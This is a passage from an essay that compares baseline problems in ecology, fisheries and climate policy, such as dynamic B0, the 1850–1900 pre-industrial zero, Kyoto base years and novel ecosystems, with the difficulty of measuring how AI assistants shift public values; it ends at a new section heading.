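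The least disturbed condition also changes over time, so a method that was supposed to avoid Pauly's problem can still suffer from it. If the best streams deteriorate from 12 species to 10 over the next decade, the score of the stream with 9 rises from 75% to 90%, although nothing in it has improved.

When clean sites are scarce, ecologists can sometimes compare sites under different amounts of the pressure instead. Kilgour and Stanfield (2006) did this for Canadian streams that flow into Lake Ontario. They related the condition of each stream to how much of the surrounding land was covered by roads, roofs and other hard surfaces, then used the relationship to estimate the stream's condition with less cover. Suppose a stream's health score is 40 where 20% of the land is covered, 60 where 10% is, and 70 where 5% is. The score falls by two points for each extra percentage point of cover, so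 a stream with 2% should score about 76. This method needs only a few relatively clean streams. But Kilgour and Stanfield warn that such a model cannot predict conditions outside the range of the data, so the estimate for zero cover is a guess if no stream in the sample has less than 2%.

Another difficulty is that remote places often differ from the rest in ways unrelated to the pressure. *Sustainable reference points for multispecies coral reef fisheries* uses marine reserves and reefs far from people to estimate how many fish a reef would hold without fishing. To make a fair comparison with fished reefs, the researchers adjusted this estimate for each reef's temperature, the productivity of the surrounding ocean, the amount of living coral, and whether it was an atoll.

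Most of these adjustments are sensible, since fishing does not change the sea's temperature. Coral is a harder case because fishing can reduce it. Parrotfish graze on seaweed, and where fishers have removed them, seaweed can crowd out coral. If the model predicts fewer fish on a reef with less coral, it includes some of the damage from fishing in the reference as if it were natural. This lowers the reference and makes the reef seem to be in better condition than it is.

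### When the reference absorbs the damage

Dynamic B0 has the same weakness. The scientists assume that the good and bad years for young fish would have been the same without fishing, which is sometimes false. Trawlers may have torn up the seabed where young fish shelter, or crews may have thrown small fish overboard dead without recording them. In both cases fishing reduced the number of young fish, but the model counts the shortage as a bad year.

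The error can also come from the model's curve for how many young a given number of adults will produce. Suppose conditions in the sea have not changed. Fishing has reduced the spawning stock to 30% of its unfished level, and with so few adults, the number of young has fallen to 60% of its unfished level. The modellers have wrongly assumed that a stock of this size would still produce 90% as many young as an unfished one. They find only two-thirds of the young they expected and infer that conditions have worsened. When they rerun the model without fishing, they keep these supposedly worse conditions, so dynamic B0 comes out at about 67% of its true value. The stock then appears to be at about 45% of its unfished level instead of 30%, and managers using a 40% limit would let the fleet keep fishing.

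If the limit is a share of dynamic B0, the mistake can compound. Continued fishing further reduces the number of young, the modellers attribute that decline to changes in the sea too, and the limit falls again. Penney and colleagues accept that the method is only as reliable as the curve relating recruitment to the number of adults. They note that an apparent change in a stock's productivity can vanish if modellers assume a stronger relationship between the two.

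The researchers also tested several rules for setting catches on simulated stocks whose productivity changed over time. Under rules that used dynamic B0, average catches were slightly higher and steadier and fisheries closed less often, but fewer fish remained in the sea and the simulated assessments had larger errors. Stocks fell below the limit measured against static B0 and did not reach even the target measured against dynamic B0. The static rule kept stocks above the static limit and at the dynamic target. These results are a serious point against fully dynamic rules, though the researchers do not yet know why the errors were larger.

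One compromise they tried was to let the target move but fix the limit at a share of static B0. Managers can then accept that a less productive sea will support fewer fish, without treating every decline as natural. How low to set the limit is a separate decision, which depends on how few adults a species can have and still recover.

The other safeguard is to demand good evidence before lowering the reference. Penney and colleagues scored each stock from 0 to 3 on four things: how long productivity had seemed low, how reliable the data were, whether modellers had tested other explanations, and whether the cause had a plausible explanation. Jackass morwong scored 9 out of 12. Its young drift in the open sea for an unusually long time, and the decline coincided with a southward shift in ocean currents. Redfish scored 4, and its low numbers of young were consistent with overfishing alone.

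Scientists disagree about how much of this evidence to require. Many of the people Penney and colleagues consulted wanted clear proof, and some wanted to know the biological mechanism. Penney and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever establish the mechanism for most of these fish. Participants in a US workshop organized by the Cooperative Institute for the North Atlantic Region (CINAR) thought that knowing the mechanism was highly desirable but not essential. Waiting for proof also carries a risk. In an earlier simulation of jackass morwong, the stock was in more danger when managers wrongly assumed that productivity had not changed than when they wrongly assumed that it had.

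Even a detailed list of environmental causes may leave a lot unexplained. *Climate-Driven Variation in Yellowfin Tuna Productivity*, a study of the western and central Pacific, includes several measures of climate in its model. The researchers still needed a separate term for the passage of time, which they interpret as a residual or cumulative effect whose cause they have not identified. So it would be unsafe to assume that whatever remains after accounting for the recorded catch is natural.

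### What public values can offer

The term "AI-shaped values" implies a comparison with what the same public would value without AI. To estimate the difference, a researcher would need either a tested model of how opinion changes for other reasons or people who have not been exposed to AI.

Public opinion research has no model as well tested as a good fish stock model. The simplest substitute is to extend the trend from before AI, but this can be badly wrong. According to Gallup's polls, support for same-sex marriage in the United States rose from 27% in 1996 to 40% in 2009, or about one percentage point a year. At that rate it would have reached 46% in 2015, but it reached 60%. If a persuasive chatbot had come out in 2009, a researcher who trusted the trend would have wrongly attributed the extra 14 points to it. A more elaborate model might have done better, but researchers would have to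 test it on changes it had not been fitted to, and there have been few large changes on any one question.

Comparison groups are easier to imagine. In the condolence letters example, public approval rose from 20% to 65%. Suppose it rose only to 50% among people who had never used an AI system. AI would then seem to account for 15 of the 45 points, and something else for the other 30.

The difficulties with streams and reefs all apply here, by inference. People who avoid AI may be older or more suspicious of technology, just as remote reefs differ from those near a city. Those who avoid AI still receive letters that others wrote with it, read articles that journalists drafted with it, and talk to friends who use it. They are the least disturbed group, and their 50% may already include some AI influence. If it does, the influence is larger than 15 points. As AI spreads, the gap between the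 two groups could shrink while AI's total influence grows.

Adjusting for differences between the groups can make the comparison worse. A researcher might compare only users and non-users who trust technology equally. But if using an assistant has increased people's trust in technology, this adjustment removes part of the effect she wanted to measure, as happened with the coral.

She could instead compare heavy and light users, as Kilgour and Stanfield compared streams, and estimate how opinion changes with each extra hour of use. If her sample includes no one without exposure, she could not safely extend that estimate to such people. Places that have gone without a product are not much help either. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks in 2023, after an order from the country's data protection authority. That is too short to expect views on sincerity to change, and Italians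 could still read what people elsewhere had written with it.

The method is more promising for a single feature than for AI as a whole. Controlled experiments can estimate the effects of brief exposure, and a company could run a longer one by withholding the condolence feature from a randomly chosen tenth of its customers for a year. The two groups should be alike at the start, so a later gap in their views would be good evidence of the effect of access to the feature. The gap would not include any change that receiving such letters had caused in both groups.

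## Fixing a dated zero point and setting limits separately

On the Rhine, Höhler points out, the zero on a river gauge depends on where engineers placed the gauge. Zero is usually not the bottom of the river, and nobody thinks the river ought to stand there. The mark is useful because people agreed on it, can measure from it and have left it in place. To know how high the water may safely rise, a town has to check the height of its houses.

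People who hold the third position likewise think that a baseline only has to be dated, measurable and kept. It need not be natural or ideal, and the limit is a separate decision. They therefore don't have to settle whether the real North America was that of 1492 or that of the Pleistocene, or model a world without people. Climate policy is the best-developed example, although policymakers arrived at this approach partly by accident.

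### Why 1850–1900

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to hold the rise in global average temperature "well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels" and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C, but they did not say when "pre-industrial" was. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had been using two dates, as Thorne, Nicklas and colleagues (2026) recount in *How well can we quantify when 1.5°C of global warming has been exceeded?* In 2007 the IPCC dated the start of the industrial era, "somewhat arbitrarily", to 1750, and it still measures the heating effect of greenhouse gases from that year. But it measures temperature change from the 1850–1900 average, which it describes as an approximation to pre-industrial conditions.

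The IPCC's *AR6 WGI SPM*, the summary for policymakers from its sixth assessment, describes 1850–1900 as the earliest period with enough observations across the globe to estimate its temperature. Before 1850, almost all land weather stations were in Europe, and ships took most of their readings in the Atlantic and Indian Oceans. Colin Morice of the UK's Met Office, quoted in thinc.blog's *New Data Extends Global Temperature Rise* (2025), attributed the choice of 1850 to "essentially practical considerations" and added that industrialization began earlier.

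The final draft of the IPCC's fifth assessment called 1850–1900 "pre-industrial", but governments had the word deleted at the approval session in 2013, according to *Estimating Changes in Global Temperature Since the Preindustrial Period* (Hawkins, Ortega and colleagues, 2017). The assessment kept the dates but made no claim about how natural the period was.

Hawkins and his colleagues chose 1720–1800 as their pre-industrial baseline. They wanted a period before people burned much fossil fuel, when the sun and volcanoes were about as active as they are now. The seventeenth century didn't fit because it had several large eruptions and a weak sun. After 1800 the sun weakened again, and a series of eruptions followed, including that of Tambora in 1815.

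Since hardly anyone was measuring temperature then, they had to estimate it, partly from the known influences on the climate and partly from a few long local records. One of these, for central England, covers only 0.005% of the Earth's surface but follows the global average closely over decades. They found that 1850–1900 was about 0.05°C warmer than 1720–1800, a difference too small to be statistically significant. The difference may be small because eruptions cooled the 1880s and 1890s, offsetting some early human warming. They concluded that 1850–1900 was a "reasonable pragmatic surrogate".

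In its sixth assessment in 2021, the IPCC estimated that the world warmed by 0.1°C between 1750 and 1850–1900, with a range from −0.1°C to 0.3°C. It estimated that people probably caused between 0.0°C and 0.2°C of warming over that time. So the 1850–1900 baseline that climate policymakers use as zero probably includes a small but uncertain amount of human-caused warming.

### Attempts to move the zero

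Some researchers think it contains more. McCulloch and colleagues (2024), in *300 years of sclerosponge thermometry shows global warming has exceeded 1.5 °C*, studied Caribbean sponges that live for centuries and preserve a chemical record of water temperature in their skeletons. They dated the start of industrial warming to the mid-1860s, about 80 years earlier than ships' measurements of sea temperature suggest. *Oceans may have already seen 1.7°C of warming*, in Eos, reported that they estimate total warming so far at 1.7°C.

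Thorne and colleagues object that warming in one place can exceed 1.5°C without the global average doing so. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre objected to the comparison with the Paris limit, pointing out that models of future harm measure warming from 1850–1900, so redefining "pre-industrial" does not make the expected harm any worse. Yadvinder Malhi, an ecosystem scientist at Oxford, told the centre that the sponge results did not show that the world had exceeded the Paris targets (comments also published by Science Media Centre Spain, 2024).

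The sponge study also raises the possibility that a zero point with a fixed date has been given the wrong temperature. Its estimates for the late nineteenth century are up to 0.6°C cooler than those from instruments. If those estimates held for the whole ocean, researchers would have to correct the measured temperature of 1850–1900 even if everyone kept that period as the baseline.

Jarvis and Forster (2024), in *Estimated human-induced warming from a linear temperature and atmospheric CO2 relationship*, found a way to estimate an earlier zero without old thermometers. Air bubbles in Antarctic ice show that carbon dioxide stayed at about 280 parts per million until 1700. Since 1850 the global temperature has risen with carbon dioxide in a nearly straight line:

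T = 0.0106 × (C − 280) − 0.54

where C is the concentration of carbon dioxide in parts per million and T is the temperature in °C relative to the average of 1961–1990. If C is 280, T is −0.54°C, which is their estimate of the temperature before 1700. By 2023 the concentration had risen by 142 parts per million, and they put human-caused warming at 1.49°C. When they measured from 1850–1900 instead, they got 1.31°C, the same as the IPCC's methods give.

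They accept that the straight line may be partly luck and may not continue. In the University of Leeds' *We passed 1.5°C of human-caused warming this year*, they also wrote that it would be unfair to use their earlier zero point to say the world had breached the Paris limit, because the science behind the agreement used 1850–1900 as its baseline.

The longest attempt with thermometers comes from GloSAT, a British project. Morice, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *An observational record of global gridded near-surface air temperature change*, extended the global record back to 1781 with air temperatures that sailors recorded on ships. The sun heats a ship's deck and the air around it, so the researchers corrected the daytime readings. The new record shows a colder world before 1850, but much of the cold followed volcanic eruptions. In climate simulations that started in 1750, Ballinger and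 colleagues (2026) found only about 0.1°C of human-caused warming before 1850, which agrees with the IPCC's estimate.

Thorne and colleagues recommend keeping 1850–1900 for now. They calculate that an earlier period would raise the estimate of warming by about 0.1°C and increase the uncertainty by more than that. Their recommendation carries some weight because three of them, Hawkins, Forster and Morice, had worked on earlier starting points. They would accept an earlier period if the evidence for it improved enough.

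A tenth of a degree still matters near a limit. People are warming the planet by about 0.27°C per decade, so 0.1°C is nearly four years of warming. A difference that small could affect when governments accept that they have missed their goal. Lawyers also increasingly cite the temperature record in court.

### One year, three zeros

The average temperature in 2025 was 1.39°C above that of 1850–1900, according to Climate Change Tracker's *Historic Human-Induced and Observed Global Warming*. This can be converted to other zero points using Jarvis and Forster's figures, which put 1850–1900 at 0.36°C below the 1961–1990 average and the years before 1700 at 0.54°C below that same average. The conversions are approximate because the figures come from different datasets.

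| Zero point | Temperature in 2025 | The Paris 1.5°C limit, restated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1700 | 1.57°C | 1.68°C | 0.11°C |
| 1850–1900 | 1.39°C | 1.50°C | 0.11°C |
| 1961–1990 | 1.03°C | 1.14°C | 0.11°C |

The gap between the 2025 temperature and the limit is the same in every row because changing the zero point shifts both by the same amount. Someone who takes the temperature from the first row and the limit from the second will wrongly conclude that 2025 was over the limit, because those two figures are measured from different zero points.

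One year above 1.5°C would not show that the limit had been passed, since scientists usually apply it to an average over about 20 years. The year 2024 was about 1.52°C warmer than the 1850–1900 average, but Thorne and colleagues estimated that long-term warming had reached 1.40°C by the end of that year.

### Where the limits came from

Nobody could have derived the limits of 1.5°C or 2°C from the temperature of 1850–1900. In the 1992 UN climate convention, governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate but set no temperature limit. Thorne and colleagues describe how the numbers gained scientific support. In 2001 the IPCC first related the overall effects of climate change to levels of global warming, so that policymakers could consider which risks were unacceptable. In 2015 a dialogue between experts and governments concluded that warming below a temperature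 limit should not be considered safe, because warming was already causing severe harm.

Governments then had to decide how much more harm to accept. Low-lying island states, which rising seas threaten most, had pressed for a limit of 1.5°C. The Paris text includes both 1.5°C and "well below 2°C", and its stated reason for the lower level is that it would significantly reduce the risks. Scientists could estimate the damage at each level, but they could not determine how much damage to an island was fair in exchange for slower emissions cuts elsewhere.

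Revising the zero point also doesn't change how warm the world must get before harm begins. Suppose some kind of damage begins at 0.90°C above the 1981–2010 average. An older dataset put that period at 0.60°C above 1850–1900, so the damage would begin at 1.5°C. The newer version, which corrected old sea-temperature readings and filled gaps in the record, put the same period at 0.71°C. The damage would now begin at 1.61°C, but the same amount of further warming would cause it. New evidence about harm is a better reason to reconsider a limit. For example, the IPCC's sixth assessment concluded that many serious risks arise at lower temperatures than it had thought before the Paris Agreement.

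An agreed limit can be vague even when the zero point is not. Many analysts take "well below 2°C" to mean a 66–90% chance of staying below 2°C. In *Future-proofing interpretations of the Paris Agreement's limit of well below 2 °C*, Lamboll and Rogelj (2026) point out that this interpretation would let the world get closer to 2°C as scientists became more certain of their forecasts. They prefer to state the limit as a central estimate, and they calculate that the usual interpretations correspond to 1.65–1.8°C.

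Hawkins and colleagues suggested avoiding the uncertain past. Governments could restate the goal as "well below X°C above 1986–2005", a period with much better measurements, and negotiate the value of X. This would make it easier to tell when the world had reached the limit. But the published figure for warming would be more than half a degree lower, and people who did not follow the change might think the problem had shrunk.

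### Two baselines for two purposes

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) avoids this difficulty by using two periods. The 2021 update that Höhler describes made 1991–2020 the period for current "normals", but she adds that the WMO recommended keeping 1961–1990 for assessing long-term change.

A farmer deciding what to plant needs to know what weather is usual now, and an average that includes the 1960s would mislead her. A government needs a fixed reference period to know how far the climate has changed. If it used only current normals, the baseline would warm along with the planet, much as people get used to unusual weather. The year 2025 was 1.03°C warmer than the 1961–1990 average but only about 0.68°C warmer than the 1981–2010 average, and the difference from the 1991–2020 average was smaller still.

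Höhler puts the temperature difference between the WMO's two periods at 1 degree or more, which is probably a figure for Germany. The global difference is smaller, since even the decade 2015–2024 was only about 0.9°C warmer worldwide than 1961–1990.

### Who gains from the date

If the zero point for a temperature limit changes, anyone can restate the limit to compensate. This is harder when the limit is a percentage of the baseline, as in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. Industrialized countries accepted limits on their greenhouse gas emissions for 2008–2012, mostly stated as a percentage of their 1990 emissions.

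Russia promised to keep its emissions at or below their 1990 level. In 1990 Soviet heavy industry was still running, and by the Kyoto conference in 1997 Russian emissions had fallen by roughly a third. Russia could therefore let its emissions grow by about half and still keep its promise, and it could sell any allowance it did not use. With 1997 as the base year, the same promise would have allowed no growth. The 1990 base year also helped Germany, where many East German factories closed after reunification, and Britain, where power companies were switching from coal to gas.

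Some governments also bargained over the baseline. Poland used 1988 and Hungary used the average of 1985–1987, before their industries shrank. Australia won a clause letting it count emissions from clearing land in its 1990 total. Clearing had been heavy that year and had since declined, so the clause gave Australia more room for emissions from coal and cars. The United States, which never ratified the protocol, later measured its first pledge under the Paris Agreement against 2005, when its emissions were close to their peak.

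Negotiators can offset a date that favors a country by demanding a tougher percentage from it. But then they are bargaining over the date and the limit at once, and an outsider who reads only "100% of 1990" cannot tell how much the country has agreed to do. National interests can also affect temperature baselines. Hawkins and colleagues note that moving the baseline may change how governments account for historical responsibility for emissions. An earlier date would probably assign more responsibility to Britain, which industrialized first.

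### A dated zero for public values

By inference, a dated zero for public values would be a record of opinion at a stated time, against which researchers compare every later survey. In the example of the condolence letters, the company's first survey found that 20% of the public approved. If each team of developers had to report its results against that survey, the last team would see a rise of 45 points instead of 15. Researchers could use the first survey this way without believing that the public was right then, or that its views were free of commercial influence.

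Researchers could add new surveys to the series later if they ran them alongside the old one for a while. Climatologists similarly tie temperature records that begin after 1850 to longer ones, as RealClimate (2025) explains.

A critic and a defender of the letters could then agree that approval had risen by 45 points and still disagree about whether AI caused the rise and whether it was for the better. The fixed zero point would at least keep them from basing their arguments on figures from different years.

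They would probably disagree about the date as well, for the same reasons as the parties at Kyoto. A company that starts from its second survey, when approval was 35%, can report a rise of 30 points. Its opponents might prefer to start just after a scandal had turned people against AI, so that an ordinary recovery looks like drift. Reporting the change as a percentage would make this problem worse, because approval more than tripled from the first survey to the last but less than doubled from the second. It would be fairest to choose the date before anyone knows the results. If it is too late for that, researchers could publish the change from several dates.

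A national statistics office or a group of universities could reasonably choose the zero point, since the choice depends mainly on when good data begin. The company should not choose it, because it benefits from a late date. Setting a limit requires more authority. When governments agreed on limits to warming in Paris, they could claim to speak for the people whom warming would harm. But a government that limited how far its citizens' opinions may move would probably endanger them more than the drift would.

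A legislature could more safely set a limit that binds companies. For instance, it could require an independent inquiry into a product once opinion on a practice the product promotes has moved 20 points from the zero. Citizens could still decide, after the inquiry, that they preferred their new view.

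## Setting goals without a past reference state

In south-western Australia, farmers cleared large areas of eucalyptus woodland and later abandoned some of the fields. *Novel ecosystems* (Hobbs, Higgs and Harris, 2009) explains that the chance of restoring the woodland differs from patch to patch. Where weeds have spread under standing trees, managers may be able to suppress the weeds, use fire to encourage native seedlings and repair the soil with machinery. In the old fields, the soil still holds too much phosphorus, native seed is scarce, and invasive plants crowd out native ones. Restoring woodland there would take intense effort, and the weeds could return. On some land the water table has risen and carried salt up to the roots, and Hobbs, Higgs and Harris do not consider restoration feasible there.

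People who hold the fourth position think managers of such land need a goal that does not come from its past. A reference model based on undamaged sites would describe a woodland that the salty soil can't support. A dated zero point would show how far the land has changed, but not what to do with it.

Hobbs and colleagues sort ecosystems into three groups. A historical ecosystem stays within the range over which it varied in the past. A hybrid ecosystem has moved outside that range but keeps some of its old characteristics. A novel ecosystem has changed completely in its species, the way it works, or both, and managers have no practical way to restore it. Hobbs and colleagues admit that the line between hybrid and novel is "somewhat arbitrary".

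They think such places will become common, citing an estimate that people affect about 83% of the world's land to some degree. Some newcomers are useful to native species. The Turkey oak grew in Britain before the last ice age but did not return on its own, and people reintroduced it within the past 300 years. It hosts gall wasps, many of them also non-native. Blue tits and great tits, which now lay their eggs earlier in the year, eat these wasps before their normal food appears. Felling the oaks because they are foreign would take food from native birds. Fossils suggest that a similar food web existed in the last warm period, so whether the oak is foreign depends on the date one chooses.

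For novel ecosystems, Hobbs and colleagues propose five questions in place of a historical target:

1. Is the ecosystem developing along a stable path, or could it?
2. Can it resist disturbance and recover from it?
3. Does it use energy efficiently?
4. Does it provide goods and services, such as flood control?
5. Does it give people opportunities to take part?

Managers can use one or more of these, depending on what they want, but the answers can conflict, even within the fourth question. Tamarisk, an invasive shrub, has taken over more than 400,000 hectares of riverbank in the western United States. It is poor habitat for small mammals, amphibians and reptiles, but the southwestern willow flycatcher, an endangered bird, breeds in it. Backstrom, Garrard and colleagues (2018) use this case in *Grappling with the social dimensions of novel ecosystems* to argue that whether to remove or protect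 the shrub depends on what people value. A manager can't decide whether to put the bird first just from knowing how the riverbank works.

Hobbs and colleagues also expect people's ideas about nature to change along with the ecosystems, and think many present beliefs will need adjusting. Pauly feared much the same process, in which people's standards fall as ecosystems decline, but Hobbs and colleagues want people to adjust their standards knowingly.

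### A lake with two thresholds

There is good evidence from shallow lakes that some changes are hard to undo. These lakes often show hysteresis, meaning that a system follows one path as a pressure grows and another as it eases. Reducing the pressure to its old level may therefore not restore the old state.

Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands is about 1.5 metres deep on average. It dates from 1957, when Dutch engineers reclaimed land from a larger lake. At first its water was clear, and stoneworts, which are algae that look like underwater plants, covered much of the bottom. Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues (2007), in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*, used more than 30 years of records to trace how the lake lost its clear water and regained it:

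1. Sewage works and streams from farmland carried phosphorus into the lake. By 1969 the summer average had passed 0.20 milligrams per litre. The stoneworts soon disappeared, and blooms of cyanobacteria clouded the water.
2. In 1979 the authorities cut the phosphorus entering the lake by about two-thirds and began flushing the lake with cleaner water in winter. Phosphorus and algae in the lake quickly fell to about a quarter of their peaks, but the water stayed cloudy. Loose sediment had built up on the bottom, and wind and bream, a fish that feeds there, kept stirring it up.
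3. Stoneworts returned to the shallows around 1990, after phosphorus had fallen below 0.10 milligrams per litre. For several years the water was clear above them and cloudy elsewhere.
4. Commercial fishing in the 1990s reduced the bream from about 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare. The stoneworts spread into deeper water, and zebra mussels returned and filtered out algae. From 1996 the whole lake was clear.

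The table simplifies the result.

| Phosphorus (milligrams per litre) | If the lake has been clear | If the lake has been cloudy |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Stays clear | Can clear, probably with fewer bream |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | Can stay clear | Stays cloudy |
| Above 0.20 | Turns cloudy | Stays cloudy |

At 0.15 milligrams the lake could be clear or cloudy, depending on its history. A manager who knew only that it had turned cloudy at 0.20 might have aimed for 0.15, and the lake would have stayed cloudy.

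The figures are for one lake and are less exact than they look. Nobody measured the stoneworts before 1969, so the researchers estimated their extent from counts of swans, coots and other birds that eat them. Nitrogen may also have delayed the recovery, and a run of cold winters may have helped it. Ibelings and colleagues write that field records alone cannot prove that a lake has two stable states or show exactly what moved it from one to the other.

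In 1985, six years after the cut in phosphorus, the lake was cloudy and had no stoneworts. An ecologist could have concluded in good faith that it would never recover, and would have been proved wrong within about a decade. The lake had crossed a threshold, and hysteresis made its recovery slow and expensive but not impossible.

### Cannot, or will not pay

This difference is central to the case against the concept of novel ecosystems. In *A critique of the 'novel ecosystem' concept* (2014), Murcia, Aronson and colleagues argue that nobody has demonstrated an ecological threshold that would prevent restoration. Ecologists would need long records of an ecosystem's past variation to identify one, and they rarely have them. Murcia and colleagues think the real obstacle is often cost or a lack of political will.

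The definition used by Hobbs and colleagues is open to this criticism because its thresholds include financial, cultural and technical limits as well as ecological ones. Suppose clearing weeds from a field would cost $2 million, and the local government will spend only $500,000. Under this definition, the field may have crossed a threshold. If a richer government took over, the field would be restorable again, although nothing in the soil had changed.

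Murcia and colleagues also cite evidence that restoration works. One review of 89 projects found that restored sites reached on average 80–86% of the biodiversity and ecosystem services of comparable undamaged sites. Another review, of 621 restored or created wetlands, found that they recovered 75% on average within 50–100 years. In 1992, workers at Lanphere Dunes in California began pulling invasive beachgrass by hand from an 11-hectare pilot area. They eliminated it in five years, and native plants spread.

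These results are good evidence against giving up early, but weaker evidence about the worst places, because people probably attempt restoration where they expect it to work. The dunes still need weeding every year because beachgrass keeps arriving from nearby. Murcia and colleagues reasonably count this as a success, though the weeding needs continued funding.

Their other worry is that companies will use the label as a "license to trash". A mining company could argue that a site is already novel to get a permit, or to avoid paying for repairs afterwards. The more thoroughly a company damaged the land, the better its case would be for leaving it that way. In *Conservationists in conflict*, Woodworth quotes Kingsley Dixon, one of the critics, as saying that people were already using the term to excuse weed-infested land, though his remark does not show how common the abuse is.

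Hobbs, Higgs and Harris (2014) replied that the critique contained "mischaracterizations, misrepresentations, and selective uses of evidence". In a book published the year before, they had denied that the concept was an argument for giving up or that novelty was good in itself. *Managing the Whole Landscape* (Hobbs et al., 2014) describes landscapes as mosaics in which managers could restore some patches and set other goals for the rest. But according to Woodworth, Hobbs and his colleagues conceded when pressed that most ecosystems could be restored with enough resources.

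*Novel ecosystems and policy-making* offers a different defence, arguing that ecological thresholds are hard to separate from the social and institutional setting in which people manage the land. A government has to consider both when it makes the final decision, but separating them beforehand is still useful. If voters hear only that a wetland cannot recover, when in fact it could for $2 million, they cannot decide whether recovery is worth the money.

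The dispute was still unresolved in 2026. The British Ecological Society's *Novel ecosystems* takes the proponents' side, warning that forcing a stable novel ecosystem back to its old state could make it collapse. A Substack essay, *Is restoration chasing ghosts?*, criticizes restorers for still relying heavily on fixed historical references. The Society for Ecological Restoration's standards and the European Union's restoration law combine elements of both positions. They treat recovery as the normal goal but accept environmental change as a reason to depart from it. Making recovery the default seems right, given how the cloudy lake would have looked in 1985.

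### The past as evidence

Social scientists have questioned past reference states for reasons that don't depend on thresholds. In *Beyond Baselines*, Campbell, Gray and colleagues (2009) accept that shifting baseline syndrome is a useful idea. But they argue that researchers make value judgements when they decide what past ecosystems looked like and whether to rebuild them. They say researchers should acknowledge these judgements and involve the people who use the sea.

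A doctoral researcher's notes, *(Campbell et al., 2009) Beyond Baselines* (2015), list three assumptions that the paper disputes: that a natural baseline exists and people can agree on it, that scientists can describe it accurately, and that managers can restore it. The cod off eastern Canada are a reason to doubt the third assumption. The government stopped fishing there in 1992, but the stock may have failed to recover because the temperature and layering of the water had changed. The notes also record an objection to treating people as outsiders who only damage the sea. A manager whose ideal is a sea without fishers can easily overlook how a smaller fleet would affect a fishing town.

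Ecologists who no longer use the past as a template still need to know about it. *The changing role of history in restoration ecology* (2014), by Higgs, Falk, Hobbs, Harris and colleagues, names three remaining uses for historical knowledge: guiding scientific interpretation, recognizing what earlier events have left behind, and influencing the choices open to people who intervene in an ecosystem. The cases above can illustrate all three. Without records from the 1960s, nobody would know that Lake Veluwe lost its stoneworts at a higher phosphorus level than the one at which they returned. An ecologist who knows that a field was once farmed will test it for leftover phosphorus before planting trees. And fossils of old food webs may make a manager more willing to leave the Turkey oaks standing.

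Case and Hallett (2021) make a similar distinction between historical fidelity (how far restorers base their goals on the past) and historical knowledge. A manager can give up fidelity and still rely on knowledge. She may need records more than before, because without them she can't tell whether a place has changed beyond recovery or has only been neglected since before she arrived.

### Protecting the ability to revise values

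None of these ecologists applies the idea to public values, so the rest is inference. Someone who took the fourth position on AI-shaped values would not try to return opinion to where it stood before AI. In the condolence letter example, approval rose from 20% to 65%, and people may have had good reasons, perhaps that more widows now receive a letter. But the ecologists' five questions do not supply a good alternative goal. Two of them favour stability and resistance to disturbance, and a set of values can have both because nobody dares to question it. Lake Veluwe's cloudy state also resisted disturbance, which was the main obstacle to clearing the water.

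A better goal is to protect the conditions under which people can change their minds, whatever they think now. People need to be able to dissent without suffering serious consequences, to meet a range of views, and to find arguments their society has rejected. John Stuart Mill defended similar conditions in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that a rejected opinion may be right and that people who never hear objections to a true opinion come to hold it as a "dead dogma".

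For the letters, this would mean that a person who finds them insincere can say so without seeming rude or backward. And when a user asks whether to send one, an assistant could explain why many people used to think that mourners deserved the writer's own words. The range of views is harder to protect, because if a million users ask an assistant the same question and get the same sensible answer, each may be better informed, but they may also disagree less with one another.

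Hysteresis may be a reason to act early. Suppose that people let AI assistants write their letters for 15 years and schools stop teaching children to write them. If the public then turns against AI-written letters, people will have to relearn a skill they could have kept with little effort. Approval might fall back to 20% while most people keep sending the letters. Hysteresis in lakes isn't evidence that this would happen with letter writing, but the possibility is worth checking before a practice disappears.

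The critics' warnings apply here as well. When a company claims that the public can no longer do without its product, it may only mean that going back would be expensive, perhaps mainly for the company. It could also cite the proposal to justify pushing opinion as far as it likes, claiming that debate remains open even if it publishes the opposing arguments only on a help page that few people read.

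Researchers would therefore have to test whether people use these freedoms. They could ask users to give the best argument against their own view and to say whether they would feel comfortable making it to a friend. Although this approach doesn't use a past opinion as its reference state, researchers would still need dated records of earlier answers. Without them, if the range of views narrowed slowly, each new team could take the narrower range as normal, as Pauly's fisheries scientists did with fish stocks.

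### Are these conditions just old values?

Dissent and open argument are values too, and Mill defended them at a particular time and place. Many societies have ranked obedience, unity or revealed truth above them. Parents in a strict religious community may keep their children off the internet specifically to shield them from arguments the community rejects, and they won't see a rule that guarantees access as neutral. Backstrom and colleagues, including Hobbs, argue similarly that choosing to manage an ecosystem for novelty is as subjective as choosing to restore what was there before European colonization. By the same reasoning, protecting the ability to revise values is as much a value judgement as protecting the opinions of 2021.

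The objection is correct that the proposal is not neutral, but choices that rest on values can still differ in how easily people can correct them. If a society protects the opinions of 2021 and some were wrong, it has protected the mistakes too. If it protects dissent and later comes to value unity more, its members can argue for that and change the rules. The reverse would be harder, because a society that had silenced its dissenters would have few people left to argue for letting them speak. This argument won't persuade someone who is certain she already has the truth, since she sees nothing to correct.

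A harder case is a majority that wants to use its freedom to abolish the freedom of later generations. If defenders of the proposal allow this, they fail to protect the ability to revise, but if they forbid it, they are preserving one value from the past. They can justify forbidding it by pointing to what later generations would lose, but they cannot also claim to have no reference state.

They also have to decide how prominent a rejected argument should be. Few people would want an assistant to volunteer the case against votes for women whenever someone asked about an election, and women would be harmed most if it did. The argument would remain available if a library kept a copy and students who asked about it got an accurate answer. The strict religious community might accept a similarly modest rule, under which adults can read what they like and leave if they wish, but nobody has to present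 the arguments to them unasked.

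## The objection that values can improve and have no outside measure

Critics of the analogy with ecology think that anyone who judges a change in values is using one set of values to judge another, as when someone defends dissent against a community that prizes unity. By contrast, a fishing company and an environmental group may disagree about every quota, but both can accept the same estimate of the cod population on the Scotian Shelf, because they don't have to agree on how many fish there should be to estimate how many there are.

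Surveys allow something similar for values, up to a point. Critics and defenders of the condolence letters can agree on how far approval has risen. Whether the public now judges sincerity better or worse is a separate question, and the public that would have to answer it has itself changed. Measuring cod avoids this problem because the scales stay the same when the fish disappear.

### Is "degraded" a fact about a marsh?

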